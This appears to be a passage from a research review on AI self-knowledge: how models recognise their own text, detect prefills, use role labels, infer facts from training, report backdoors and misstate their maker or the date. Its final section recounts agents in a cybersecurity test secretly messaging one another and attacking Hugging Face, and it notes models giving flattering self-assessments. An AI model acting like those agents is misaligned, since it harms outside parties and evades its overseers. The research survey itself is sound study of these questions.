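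G. and Lindsey offer a possible explanation. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the assistant's messages, so it becomes more confident about what the assistant will write next. Its own messages then contain few words to which it assigned low probability, and the absence of such words makes it more confident still. If this is right, the model acquired strong habits rather than an ability to tell authors apart as such, and its internal state depends on whether the text follows those habits. G. and Lindsey do not claim this is a full account, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning, in which a model does learn from its own outputs, could produce another kind of recognition.

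### How surprise changes confidence

The explanation depends on a link from surprise to confidence, which G. and Lindsey tested directly. The surprise of a token is *S* = −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model had given it. A token with a probability of 50 per cent has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 per cent has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When a model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, their average surprise equals its entropy. The average surprise of text from elsewhere need not equal the model's entropy.

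They fixed a piece of text, added one token from somewhere in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and measured how much the entropy of the following prediction changed. Over many texts and tokens the results roughly fitted a line:

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β.

More surprising tokens made the model less certain about what came next. The slope *a* was similar for the base model on web pages and for the assistant model both on web pages and at the start of a chat answer. The constant β was close to zero on web pages but strongly negative in the chat, so in the chat even a token exactly as surprising as expected made the model more certain.

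The model also represents surprise internally. When G. and Lindsey pushed Llama's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its entropy rose, and when they pushed them towards the pattern for low surprise, it fell. Pushing the activations along the directions that represent entropy had almost no effect. The surprise signal is loosely like corollary discharge, in that the network compares each word with what it had predicted. But an animal's brain predicts the results of commands it has sent, whereas the language model makes this comparison for every word it reads, whoever wrote it.

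### Reporting a prefilled answer

Testers often prefill a model's answer, which means they write its first words and let the model continue. To see whether a model can notice this, G. and Lindsey first looked at what it plans before it starts. They gave Llama vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and collected 50 answers to each. The assistant model chose the same topic far more often than the base model did, so it had a fairly definite topic planned before its first word. When the researchers began the answer with a different topic, such as by writing "Haggis is", the assistant model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model's entropy was lower with the prefilled opening, perhaps because those words narrowed down a choice it had not yet made.

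Researchers then told Llama there was an even chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer (a prefill), and asked it after it had finished whether this had happened. For five topics it reliably detected a prefill, giving the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers altered the model's stored record of the user's request. A language model keeps some of the numbers it computes for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the numbers for the vague request with those for "Describe haggis" and left the answer unchanged. The stored request now matched the prefilled words, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. They also made the same replacement when nothing had been prefilled and the model had chosen its own topic.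 The stored request then no longer matched the answer, and the model wrongly classified its answer as prefilled for all eight topics tested.

The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its stored plan only when it has to report. This comparison doesn't use the surprise mechanism. Applying only the part of the change that lay along the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict as it was, while applying only the rest changed it completely. The model thus has at least two ways of telling that words are not its own, and one can operate without the other.

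The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to how it reached its verdicts. In a published example, it explained a correct verdict by saying that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested that it look for changes in style, but the experiment points to the plan as the basis for the verdict.

### Familiar text that the model disowns

Low surprise can't be the only sign a model uses to recognize its own writing, because well-known texts are also easy for it to predict. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts and asked whether it had written them. The model gave "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries, but close to zero for passages such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, even though it predicted those passages with great confidence. Something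 else, possibly the model's knowledge of who wrote them, must override their familiarity.

The model also identified summaries by its own base model as its own almost as readily as summaries it had written itself. But it did not identify as its own much of what the same network had written while playing other characters. Answering later as the ordinary assistant, it identified text it had written as a librarian as its own with a probability of 0.89, but text it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 0.05. The model in these tests recognises the writing of the assistant character that post-training created, and not everything its network has produced. Its answer about the pirate text is a mistake only if "you" in the question means the network rather than the character.

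G. extended this to 22 characters, each judging the others' texts. The ordinary assistant's answers correlated at −0.81 with the difference between its own uncertainty on a text and that of the character who wrote it. This comparison with the author did not predict the answers of striking characters such as the dragon or the pirate. Their answers could instead be predicted from how much more certain they were on a text than the assistant would have been. In seven of eight such cases, the assistant was among the three best of the 23 baselines tried.

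G. suggests that the model in effect weighs whether it or another author wrote the text. Each token multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by the probability the model would have given that token, divided by the probability the other author would have given it. If the tokens are on average 0.1 nats less surprising when the model is assumed to be the author, a 30-token sentence multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20, so one sentence can provide a good deal of evidence. G. did not test this account directly.

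An intervention showed that activation directions related to entropy affect the model's claims of authorship. Pushing activations one way along these directions made Llama claim nearly every summary as its own, including those by people, and pushing them the other way made it disown nearly all of them. This seems to conflict with the finding that verdicts on prefilling do not depend on those directions, and with Ackerman and Panickssery's result that an 8-billion-parameter Llama's claims had little to do with how surprising a text was. But the tasks differ, since a model has a plan to compare with its own latest answer but not with an isolated summary. Model size may also matter, because the entropy effect is weak in small models.

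### The same words under three labels

Chat software normally labels each message, so a model doesn't have to infer who wrote it. The labels are part of the chat template, the format in which the software presents a conversation to the model. They mark each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system (usually the company's instructions). To test how models use these labels, Li and colleagues wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in a conversation three times, once under each label. The model hadn't written any of them, so only the label could identify a message as the model's own.

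Li and colleagues first compared activations. For each text and layer, they divided the distance between the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to those two. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, the ratio is 0.25, so the assistant version stands well apart. They call this difference a self-index. They counted a layer as having a self-index if the assistant version stood apart more than either of the others did in at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts reserved for testing. They counted a model as having one if at least one of its layers after the first third did.

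Of 25 models from 14 developers, 13 had a self-index, a representation that treats the model's own role as special. The other 12 received the same kind of label but did not set their own messages apart in this way, so the label does not automatically produce a self-index.

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. Seven models recognised their own messages, meaning they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those than for any others. The gap varied widely among the seven. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 per cent of its own messages and none of the others, whereas EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17 per cent of its own and up to 5 per cent of the others. Six models had a self-index but failed to recognise their messages, and no model recognised them without one. If the seven recognising models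 were scattered at random among the 25, the probability that all of them would be among the 13 with a self-index is 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.004. The true figure is less certain because several of the models are closely related.

The three versions differ only in their labels, so if a model answers differently, its activations must also differ somewhere. Less predictably, this difference singled out the model's own role and was present even when nobody asked about authorship. In the models that recognised their messages, the label also changed the predictions for the message's own words. The assistant version typically differed from the user and system versions about five times as much as those two differed from each other.

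The most informative tests altered the self-index. At each layer, Li and colleagues found the eight directions along which a text's activations differed most between the assistant and user labels. They then replaced the values along those directions in an assistant message with the values from the same text labelled as a user message. They tested six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and the rate at which the models identified the message as their own fell to 7 per cent or less in every case. The reverse replacement made the models identify user messages as their own, but the effect varied. It closed 9 per cent of the gap between user and assistant messages in GLM-5.3-Flash and more than 100 per cent in two other models. The models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, so general disruption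 does not explain the results.

A number-guessing game tested whether the self-index affects how a model acts as well as how it answers questions about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message states that its writer is the setter, and the model then takes its turn. The model should say "Go ahead" if the message carries the assistant label and guess a number if it carries the user label. When the researchers removed the self-index from the model's own message, gpt-oss-120b stopped acting as the setter in all 100 games. Adding it to a user's message made gpt-oss-20b act as the setter in 56 or 72 per cent more of its games, depending on the instructions. The effects of the other edits ranged from about this size to none, but no edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction. Two of the six models could not tell the roles apart in this game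 even without edits.

Some of what looks like a self-index may depend on formatting. Many templates add something besides the role name to the assistant's earlier messages, such as an empty section for reasoning. When Li and colleagues left out this section for Qwen3.8-27B in its non-reasoning mode, the probability that the model claimed its own messages dropped from 0.79 to 0.10, and most of the self-index disappeared. In reasoning mode, the model still claimed 63 per cent of them. The gpt-oss models also kept most of their ability to recognise their own messages when they couldn't see the extra formatting. All seven models that recognised their messages in the main test have templates with such additions. However, Gemma-4-31B, whose template has none, recognised its messages in a second test, where the messages followed a user's request.

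Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues infer that architecture alone does not produce the self-index. They suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model does better if it keeps its own records apart from everything else. But the two older models' templates also lack the empty section, so part of the difference could come from the format. Testing one model before and after such training, using the same template, would help settle the question.

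### When the label and the words disagree

The self-index depends on whose name is on a message, while the entropy effect depends on whether the words are ones the model would write. In ordinary use the two agree. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo needed both, because it distinguished its own words in the expected direction only under the assistant label. Later copies could do so without the label.

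Prefilling puts someone else's words under the model's label, so the label no longer shows who wrote them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied newer models than G. and Lindsey did. They asked harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier message. When asked whether any of its text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said yes in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never said yes when nothing had been inserted. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning.

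Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without reporting an insertion. It did this in 28 per cent of cases when the inserted text was an earlier message. This need not involve recognising the words as foreign, because a model with a stable preference may return to it whatever the conversation contains. Wang and colleagues found that a conflict between the text and the model's preference mainly affected whether the model returned to that preference, while differences in style mainly affected whether it reported an insertion.

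Style can also mislead models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the words than on the label. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions, which give no stylistic hints, so their results show that some models can use the label when it is the only cue, but not that they would still rely on it if the style conflicted with it.

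In longer, more realistic tasks, the models used other clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work on a software problem as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed considerably once Wang and colleagues removed them. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own software work from that of other models but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 was good on chats and close to chance on software work. When the researchers replaced one of the assistant's messages in a conversation and asked models to continue it, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change unprompted, and only rarely.

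## Whether knowledge of one's own identity, date and training arises by itself

A language model that can pick out its own words in a conversation may still not know its name, who made it or what year it is. Developers usually supply these facts in post-training or in the prompt, so a correct answer from a chatbot is little evidence that the model could have worked them out. Some researchers have approached this question by arguing from what training rewards, and others have left a fact out of the training data to see whether a model learns it anyway.

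### Why it might arise by default

Cotra argues that a model that understands how its developers train it, and what the people judging its answers want, can score higher than one that doesn't. Training strengthens whatever raises a model's score, so if the tasks are varied and the model is capable enough, training should tend to produce this understanding even if nobody aims for it.

A model could come to know its own identity, date and training by two routes. In dialogue training, developers reward an assistant for accurate statements about itself. A base model would have to infer its situation, and would do so because this improved its predictions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that awareness from dialogue training may be easier to control, and so may be less dangerous, than awareness that emerges in pretraining.

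Carlsmith extends the argument from his robot butler to software assistants. He thinks it would be hard to keep an assistant that answers email and schedules events from learning about its own situation. It may read the web, including news about the company that built it, and its developers may keep training it on its conversations with users. It might still never learn which server it runs on or exactly how its reward is calculated.

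He thinks some narrower tasks may need little situational awareness, including coding, alignment research, interpreting the internals of other models, and patching security holes. He also points out that if GPT-4 lacked situational awareness, it did many sophisticated tasks without it, so later models might do harder ones without it too. He recommends looking for ways to avoid such awareness but doesn't count on their success. If self-knowledge arises because it is useful, a model should learn only as much about itself as its tasks reward. For example, an email assistant needs to know today's date but not how many layers it has.

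It is harder to see how training would reward self-knowledge in a base model, because web pages are seldom about the model that is learning to predict them. One possible reward comes from the way developers clean their data. Suppose a company removes repeated passages so that no run of 50 tokens occurs twice in the training text, and the text includes a paper describing this procedure. If the model sees a run of 49 tokens that it has seen before, the next token can't be the one that followed last time. A model that connected the paper with its own training could use this to improve its predictions. If it would otherwise give the old continuation a probability of 0.9 and another token 0.05, ruling out the old continuation raises the other token's probability to 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If that token comes next, the model's loss on it is 0.69 nats instead of 3.0.

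But the model could get the same benefit without locating itself. After many such cases, training would give it a habit of avoiding long exact repeats rather than a belief about its training.

Berglund and colleagues also suggest that, as models grow, their picture of the world should come to include earlier language models, the companies that made them and the hardware they run on. They think it plausible that this picture would eventually include which model the system itself is, because that would make it more accurate, even if it didn't help predict the next word. This is more speculative than the argument from usefulness, since pretraining rewards only better predictions. They also leave open which stage of training will matter more. Fine-tuning uses a very small share of the training data, and it's unclear how many new concepts a model acquires from it.

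### Whether better reasoning is enough

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, present a proof that improving a model's logical reasoning increases its situational awareness. The argument runs as follows:

1. A valid rule of inference works whatever its premises are about, so a rule that is valid for chemistry is also valid for facts about oneself.
2. A general improvement in reasoning about the outside world therefore also improves reasoning about oneself.
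3. A system that holds some premises about itself will then derive more conclusions from them, and these conclusions amount to greater situational awareness.

The third step assumes that the system already has premises about itself, so the theorem has no consequences for a model without them. Sahoo and colleagues defend this assumption by observing that leading models can state that they are AI systems, name their developers and give the date when their training data ends. But developers train assistants to make exactly these kinds of statements.

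Better logic cannot remove the need for this assumption, as the centred worlds of the second section show. Lewis's two gods could be perfect logicians and still not know which mountain they were on. Suppose the truth of every premise depends only on the world *w*. If the premises are true at (*w*, *c*), then they and any conclusion that follows from them are also true at (*w*, *c*′), where *c*′ is any other position in that world. "I am the model that Google made" is true at one position and false at others, so it cannot follow from those premises.

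Sahoo and colleagues also count implicit premises, such as patterns in a user's questions or in the model's own replies. A model receives these through its input, so they could provide the missing link. But to use a premise like "my answers are cautious", it has to know which answers are its own, and many models are poor at recognizing them.

Even with a premise about itself, a model can reach the wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, a model knows that systems trained on human feedback give the kind of answers people prefer, notices that it gives such answers, and concludes that it was probably trained on human feedback. They label this *modus ponens*, the rule for deriving Q from "if P then Q" and P, but the model infers P from Q. This is a reasonable guess but not a valid deduction. A model that had only learned to imitate another system's answers would make the same guess and be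 wrong. If a model starts from a false premise, such as that it is ChatGPT when it isn't, better reasoning will lead it to more false conclusions about its maker, age and abilities.

The proof does support the weaker claim that once a model has some true information about itself, better reasoning should let it infer more from that information.

### Applying facts learned in training

A model could learn its first facts about itself from descriptions in its training data, if it can apply them without a reminder in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this ability, called out-of-context reasoning, with seven fictitious chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers asked 100 test questions for each chatbot.

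To answer as Pangolin, a model had to retrieve the description from its weights, with only the name as a cue, and then use a statement about German to reply in German, without writing out any reasoning. Without the extra training, the largest GPT-3 base model scored 2 per cent across the seven tasks.

The training worked only with varied paraphrases of each description, probably because a model can reproduce identical copies by memorising one string of words, whereas paraphrases share little except the fact. If so, a model should be better at applying facts about its predecessors than facts about itself, because when developers collect its training data, people have already described well-known older models in thousands of ways but hardly anyone has written about the new one.

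A model may also be able to infer facts that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as its distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and several together identify it as Paris. The fine-tuned model could then say which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there.

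They did this for five hidden cities at once, with 5,045 examples for each, and repeated the experiment with ten models. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that the model couldn't get the answer from a nearby city. Its estimates for such distant cities were off by an average of 283 kilometres. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or wrote out the definition of a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

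To check that a model had learned the function behind a name, Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often it gave the same definition for the names of other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5 per cent of the time. Models beat the comparison scores in all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted. But performance was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the examples were in its prompt instead of its training data, which suggests that it had inferred the hidden facts during training and not while answering.

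A model might piece together facts about its own training from scattered hints in the same way. But the name "City 50337" linked all the evidence about that city, and the test questions used the same name. Hints about a model in training have no such label unless the model can already tell that they are about itself.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

A model's own behaviour avoids this problem, because training changes the behaviour directly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe habits they had acquired from examples that never described those habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to choose risky gambles over safe payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which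 it steers an unsuspecting person into saying a target word. They then asked the models questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, and which word they wanted the user to say.

The model trained on gambles described itself correctly in all its responses, and the model trained on insecure code did so in 82 per cent. In the word game, the figure was 72 per cent when the target was "ring" and 68 per cent when it was "spring". These scores are high for self-descriptions that were neither in the fine-tuning data nor rewarded.

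Bozoukov and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would produce the same result. They trained an adapter, a small addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed, on one weight matrix in one layer. In its simplest form, called rank 1, the adapter changes the output for an input *x* by

Δ*h* = *k* (*a* · *x*) *b*,

where *a* and *b* are learned lists of numbers and *k* is a constant. The quantity *a* · *x* is a single number, so the adapter can only push the activations along the one direction *b*. This was enough to produce correct self-descriptions in 100, 85, 66 and 56 per cent of responses. Adding a fixed direction to the activations, with no adapter at all, worked about as well. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) had already found this for the risky gambles.

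So the model may not be observing its own habits. A push towards risk could make it both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the answer depending on any knowledge of those choices. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were also nearly unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the direction for one habit to questions about the other, at most 22 per cent of the responses counted as self-aware. They found a separate change for each habit and no general ability to describe oneself.

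A model's description of itself can also change when its behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average at first, 0.53 after the bad examples and 0.19 after the good ones. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

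The models' ratings of their own harmfulness were less accurate after retraining. In the trivia group, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, but the ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, which made the retraining look much more effective than it was. A shared cause could again explain much of the correlation, since a model that has learned to speak like a villain will probably also fill in a questionnaire like one. Asking the same models to rate another assistant would show how far their answers are specifically about themselves.

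In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a comparison of this kind with models that had not been given special habits. They ran 12 model configurations on nine behavioural tests, each divided into several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition was an exam subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The models had to predict these rates for themselves or for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

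| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

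A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves fitted it at least as well as its own. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, putting the rate of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than when asked the same question about a generic agent.

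One might object that there was little distinctive behaviour to predict. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's reliable variation other models' behaviour could not explain, using

1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation with the other models' average and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is about 0.44. It was only 0.04 for exam ability, where all the models found the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for some tests of agents following company policies. On those, the models had much to report about themselves and still predicted it poorly.

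These findings are compatible with the experiments on risky gambles. Betley's method is to give a model one strong habit and ask it about the habit as a whole. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model's behaviour would be better or worse, which requires much more detailed knowledge. A model might correctly call itself a risk-taker without knowing which risks it takes most often.

Models are also bad at reporting what triggers their hidden behaviours. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), models with five kinds of backdoor almost never named their own trigger after supervised fine-tuning, scoring at most 0.008 out of 1. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for proposing triggers that worked raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1. Another method trains one adapter on many models with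 known hidden behaviours, then attaches it to a new model so that the model describes its own. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this method on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, whose reporting rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

### What chat models have been told

The Situational Awareness Dataset tests a broader range of self-knowledge, including facts about a model's own training. Sahoo and colleagues cite it to support their judgement that leading models reliably recognise themselves as AI systems and are beginning to distinguish between kinds of setting. But a chat model's score reflects both what it has worked out and what its developers taught it. Berglund and colleagues remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT appeared to have much better situational awareness than base models, as one would expect if most of it came from post-training. Testers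 can separate the two sources by giving the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it, or by asking about facts that the developers did not teach.

Models' mistakes about who made them are useful evidence, because developers have no reason to teach a model that a competitor made it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and directed a user to OpenAI's website for developers. Such mistakes led to suspicions that some companies were reselling other companies' models under new names. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found that the seven models were distinct from the ones they claimed to be, so the researchers attributed the claims to hallucination.

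In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and these counts overlap because some models made different claims on different occasions. *Just Ask* attributes the errors to the dominance of text from these well-known laboratories in fine-tuning data. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial questions to test whether models kept to one identity, and likewise found that models that misstated their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

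The pattern is what one would expect from a text predictor. When somebody in the training data asks a chatbot who made it, the answer is often OpenAI, so a model without better information will give that answer too. The language of the question also affects which chatbot is likely to be answering. When users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4, used without ChatGPT's interface, sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's earlier models.

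About a quarter of the models in each of the first two surveys made such mistakes. The rest may have had more training on their own names, so their correct answers are not evidence that a model can discover its maker by itself. The mistakes suggest that a model without such training tends to repeat the most common answer.

### What year it is

Unlike the other facts, the current date cannot be in the training data. Developers stop collecting text at a cutoff date, then train the model and release it, and people use it for months or years. At best, a model can learn when its data ends and estimate how much time has passed since then. If the data ends in December 2023 and people use the model from July 2024 to June 2025, it will always be wrong to give the cutoff year as the current year.

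A model's training cutoff is difficult to estimate because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. Suppose 40 per cent of all text ever written about a year appears during that year, 30 per cent in the next, 20 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the fourth. Data that ends in December 2023 will then contain all the text about 2020, but only 70 per cent of the text about 2022 and 40 per cent of the text about 2023. The last years look less eventful than they were, so a model that judges the date by the amount of text will guess a cutoff that is too early.

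van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that base models nonetheless carry a good estimate of their cutoff in their grammar. They gave the models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. For early years the models favoured "was" or "were", and for late years "is", "are" or "will". The first year in which the second group is more probable is the model's implied present. Across 13 base models, it differed from the true cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years.

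The same models could not state the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 base models to continue texts such as a story about the current year. The average answers at different stages of pretraining ranged from 2011 to 2016, although the data ended in 2023. The answers changed with the wording, and the models assigned a probability of only about 5 per cent to the years they answered. After supervised fine-tuning, the models answered 2023 whatever the wording, with a probability of over 50 per cent.

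To find out what fine-tuning had added, the researchers repeated it with altered data. After they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make it give a definite but wrong answer. When they instead added 200 to every year in the data, the model said that it was 2223. The stated year thus depends largely on the years in the fine-tuning examples, so developers supply it even if they don't mean to.

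The year implied by a model's switch from "was" to "will" is better evidence that this knowledge arises by itself, since nobody labelled the data with a current date or trained the model to find one. But that year may be the present of the people who wrote the training text rather than the model's own. A base model predicts what those writers would put next, and most of the recent ones were writing shortly before the cutoff.

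The stated and implied years also respond to different interventions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a small OLMo2 model, trained to read the date from its prompt, with 351 different current years from 1900 to 2250. The model repeated the specified year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its implied year matched in only 1.7 per cent of cases. When told that the year was 1988, it said so but still used the past tense for years up to 2021. Larger models did somewhat better, and Qwen3.5-27B changed its implied year correctly for 53.3 per cent of the targets. Edits to the weights could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

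The implied year depended mainly on the activations at the year's position in the prompt. The researchers could change the tense by swapping one direction in those activations between prompts. They found no consistent mechanism for the stated year, because the words and layers that mattered varied with the phrasing of the question. A company that puts today's date in the prompt can therefore correct what a model says about the date without correcting how it writes about time.

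Knowing when particular events happened doesn't seem to be enough for a model to work out the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the year using questions about specific events and questions about the current state of things, but neither kind gave a clear answer. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that models could often give the year of a historical event but had trouble saying which of two events came first. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 improved when the events were further apart, but by at most 26 per cent.

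An outside tester can better estimate a model's cutoff by asking about many events from successive months and finding the point at which its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates cutoffs this way, including for models whose developers have not published one. A model answering a single question has less evidence. If it doesn't recognise an event, the event may have happened after its cutoff or been too obscure to appear in the data, or the user may have made it up.

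## Knowing the computer one runs on and where it ends

A model that can run commands can read the date from a computer's clock instead of estimating it from its training data. It can also look up the computer's name, files and network connections. But all of these belong to the computer that runs the commands, which is usually not the one that runs the model.

### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, sit on a company's servers. A process (a running program) there uses them to compute each new token. The harness that gives the model its tools may run in a different building or on the user's laptop. It sends the conversation to the servers and receives the model's output. If the output contains a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness carries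 it out, often in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other computers. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the servers, a loop that may repeat hundreds of times.

Apart from any images, that text is the network's only input, so the model has to learn about every other part through it.

| Part | How the model can learn about it |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | Observes it directly |
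| Files, clock and programs in the sandbox | Observes them by running commands, if the results are genuine |
| Notes saved from earlier work | Observes them once it opens the file or the harness inserts them |
| Passwords and other credentials | May find them among the files, but has to be told or infer what it may use them for |
| The harness | Is told which tools it has, and infers the rest from how they behave |
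| The weights | Is told the model's name, but normally never sees the numbers |
| The process on the servers | Infers it from general knowledge about how companies run models |
| Computers outside the sandbox | Can observe which ones respond, but has to be told or infer whose they are |

If an agent runs a command that counts the processors in its sandbox, the result might be two, far too few to run a large model. An agent that concluded it ran on two processors would be confusing the machine that runs its tools with the hardware that runs its network. If someone runs a small model on a laptop, however, the weights, the harness and the files may all be on one machine, and the same conclusion could be right. A model cannot learn in training which arrangement it will have, because companies and users choose it later.

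Credentials make it harder to say where an agent's computer ends. An agent with the password to a company's database can change records in another country as easily as files in its own sandbox, but its task may not cover the database. A well-built sandbox lets the agent reach exactly what it has permission to touch, so the agent can do no harm outside its task even if it does not know where the sandbox ends. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent has to work out for itself what it may touch.

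### One network, many runs

For an agent like this, "Where am I?" has several correct answers, depending on what "I" means. If "I" means the trained network, it is on every server that holds a copy of the weights. If "I" means a single run (one conversation and its files), the files are in the sandbox, while the computation happens on whichever server takes the next request. "I" can also mean the assistant character that post-training created, which many runs share and which has no single location.

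The useful answer depends on what the agent is trying to do. To know whether its notes will still exist tomorrow, it needs to know where its run stores files. To predict how another copy will answer a question, it can use the fact that both have the same weights. If it is told to stop, it needs to know which programs its run has started.

A group of OpenAI agents gave an unplanned demonstration of this in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models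 and datasets. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attackers were runs of a single internal research model. Most or all of the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents treated one another as separate, although most of them shared the same weights. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. They named themselves, often after their tasks, and called agents with the same task "exact duplicates". When a duplicate of the agent PHASEONE10841 arrived, it chose a name with a different ending so that others could tell the two apart. The duplicate had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the duplicate then called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor.

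The names therefore referred to individual runs, and the agents also distinguished between runs when they planned. They weighed their own remaining budget and chance of passing the test against what the others might gain, and some took part in experiments that could ruin their own run. Anderson and Perlis's rescue robots needed to keep track of the same kind of information.

The bookkeeping sometimes failed, as when one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. An agent signed with a private key that it kept secret, and published the matching public key so that others could check the signatures. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows that the sender holds a certain private key, but it cannot distinguish two runs that have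 copies of the same key or show which network produced the message.

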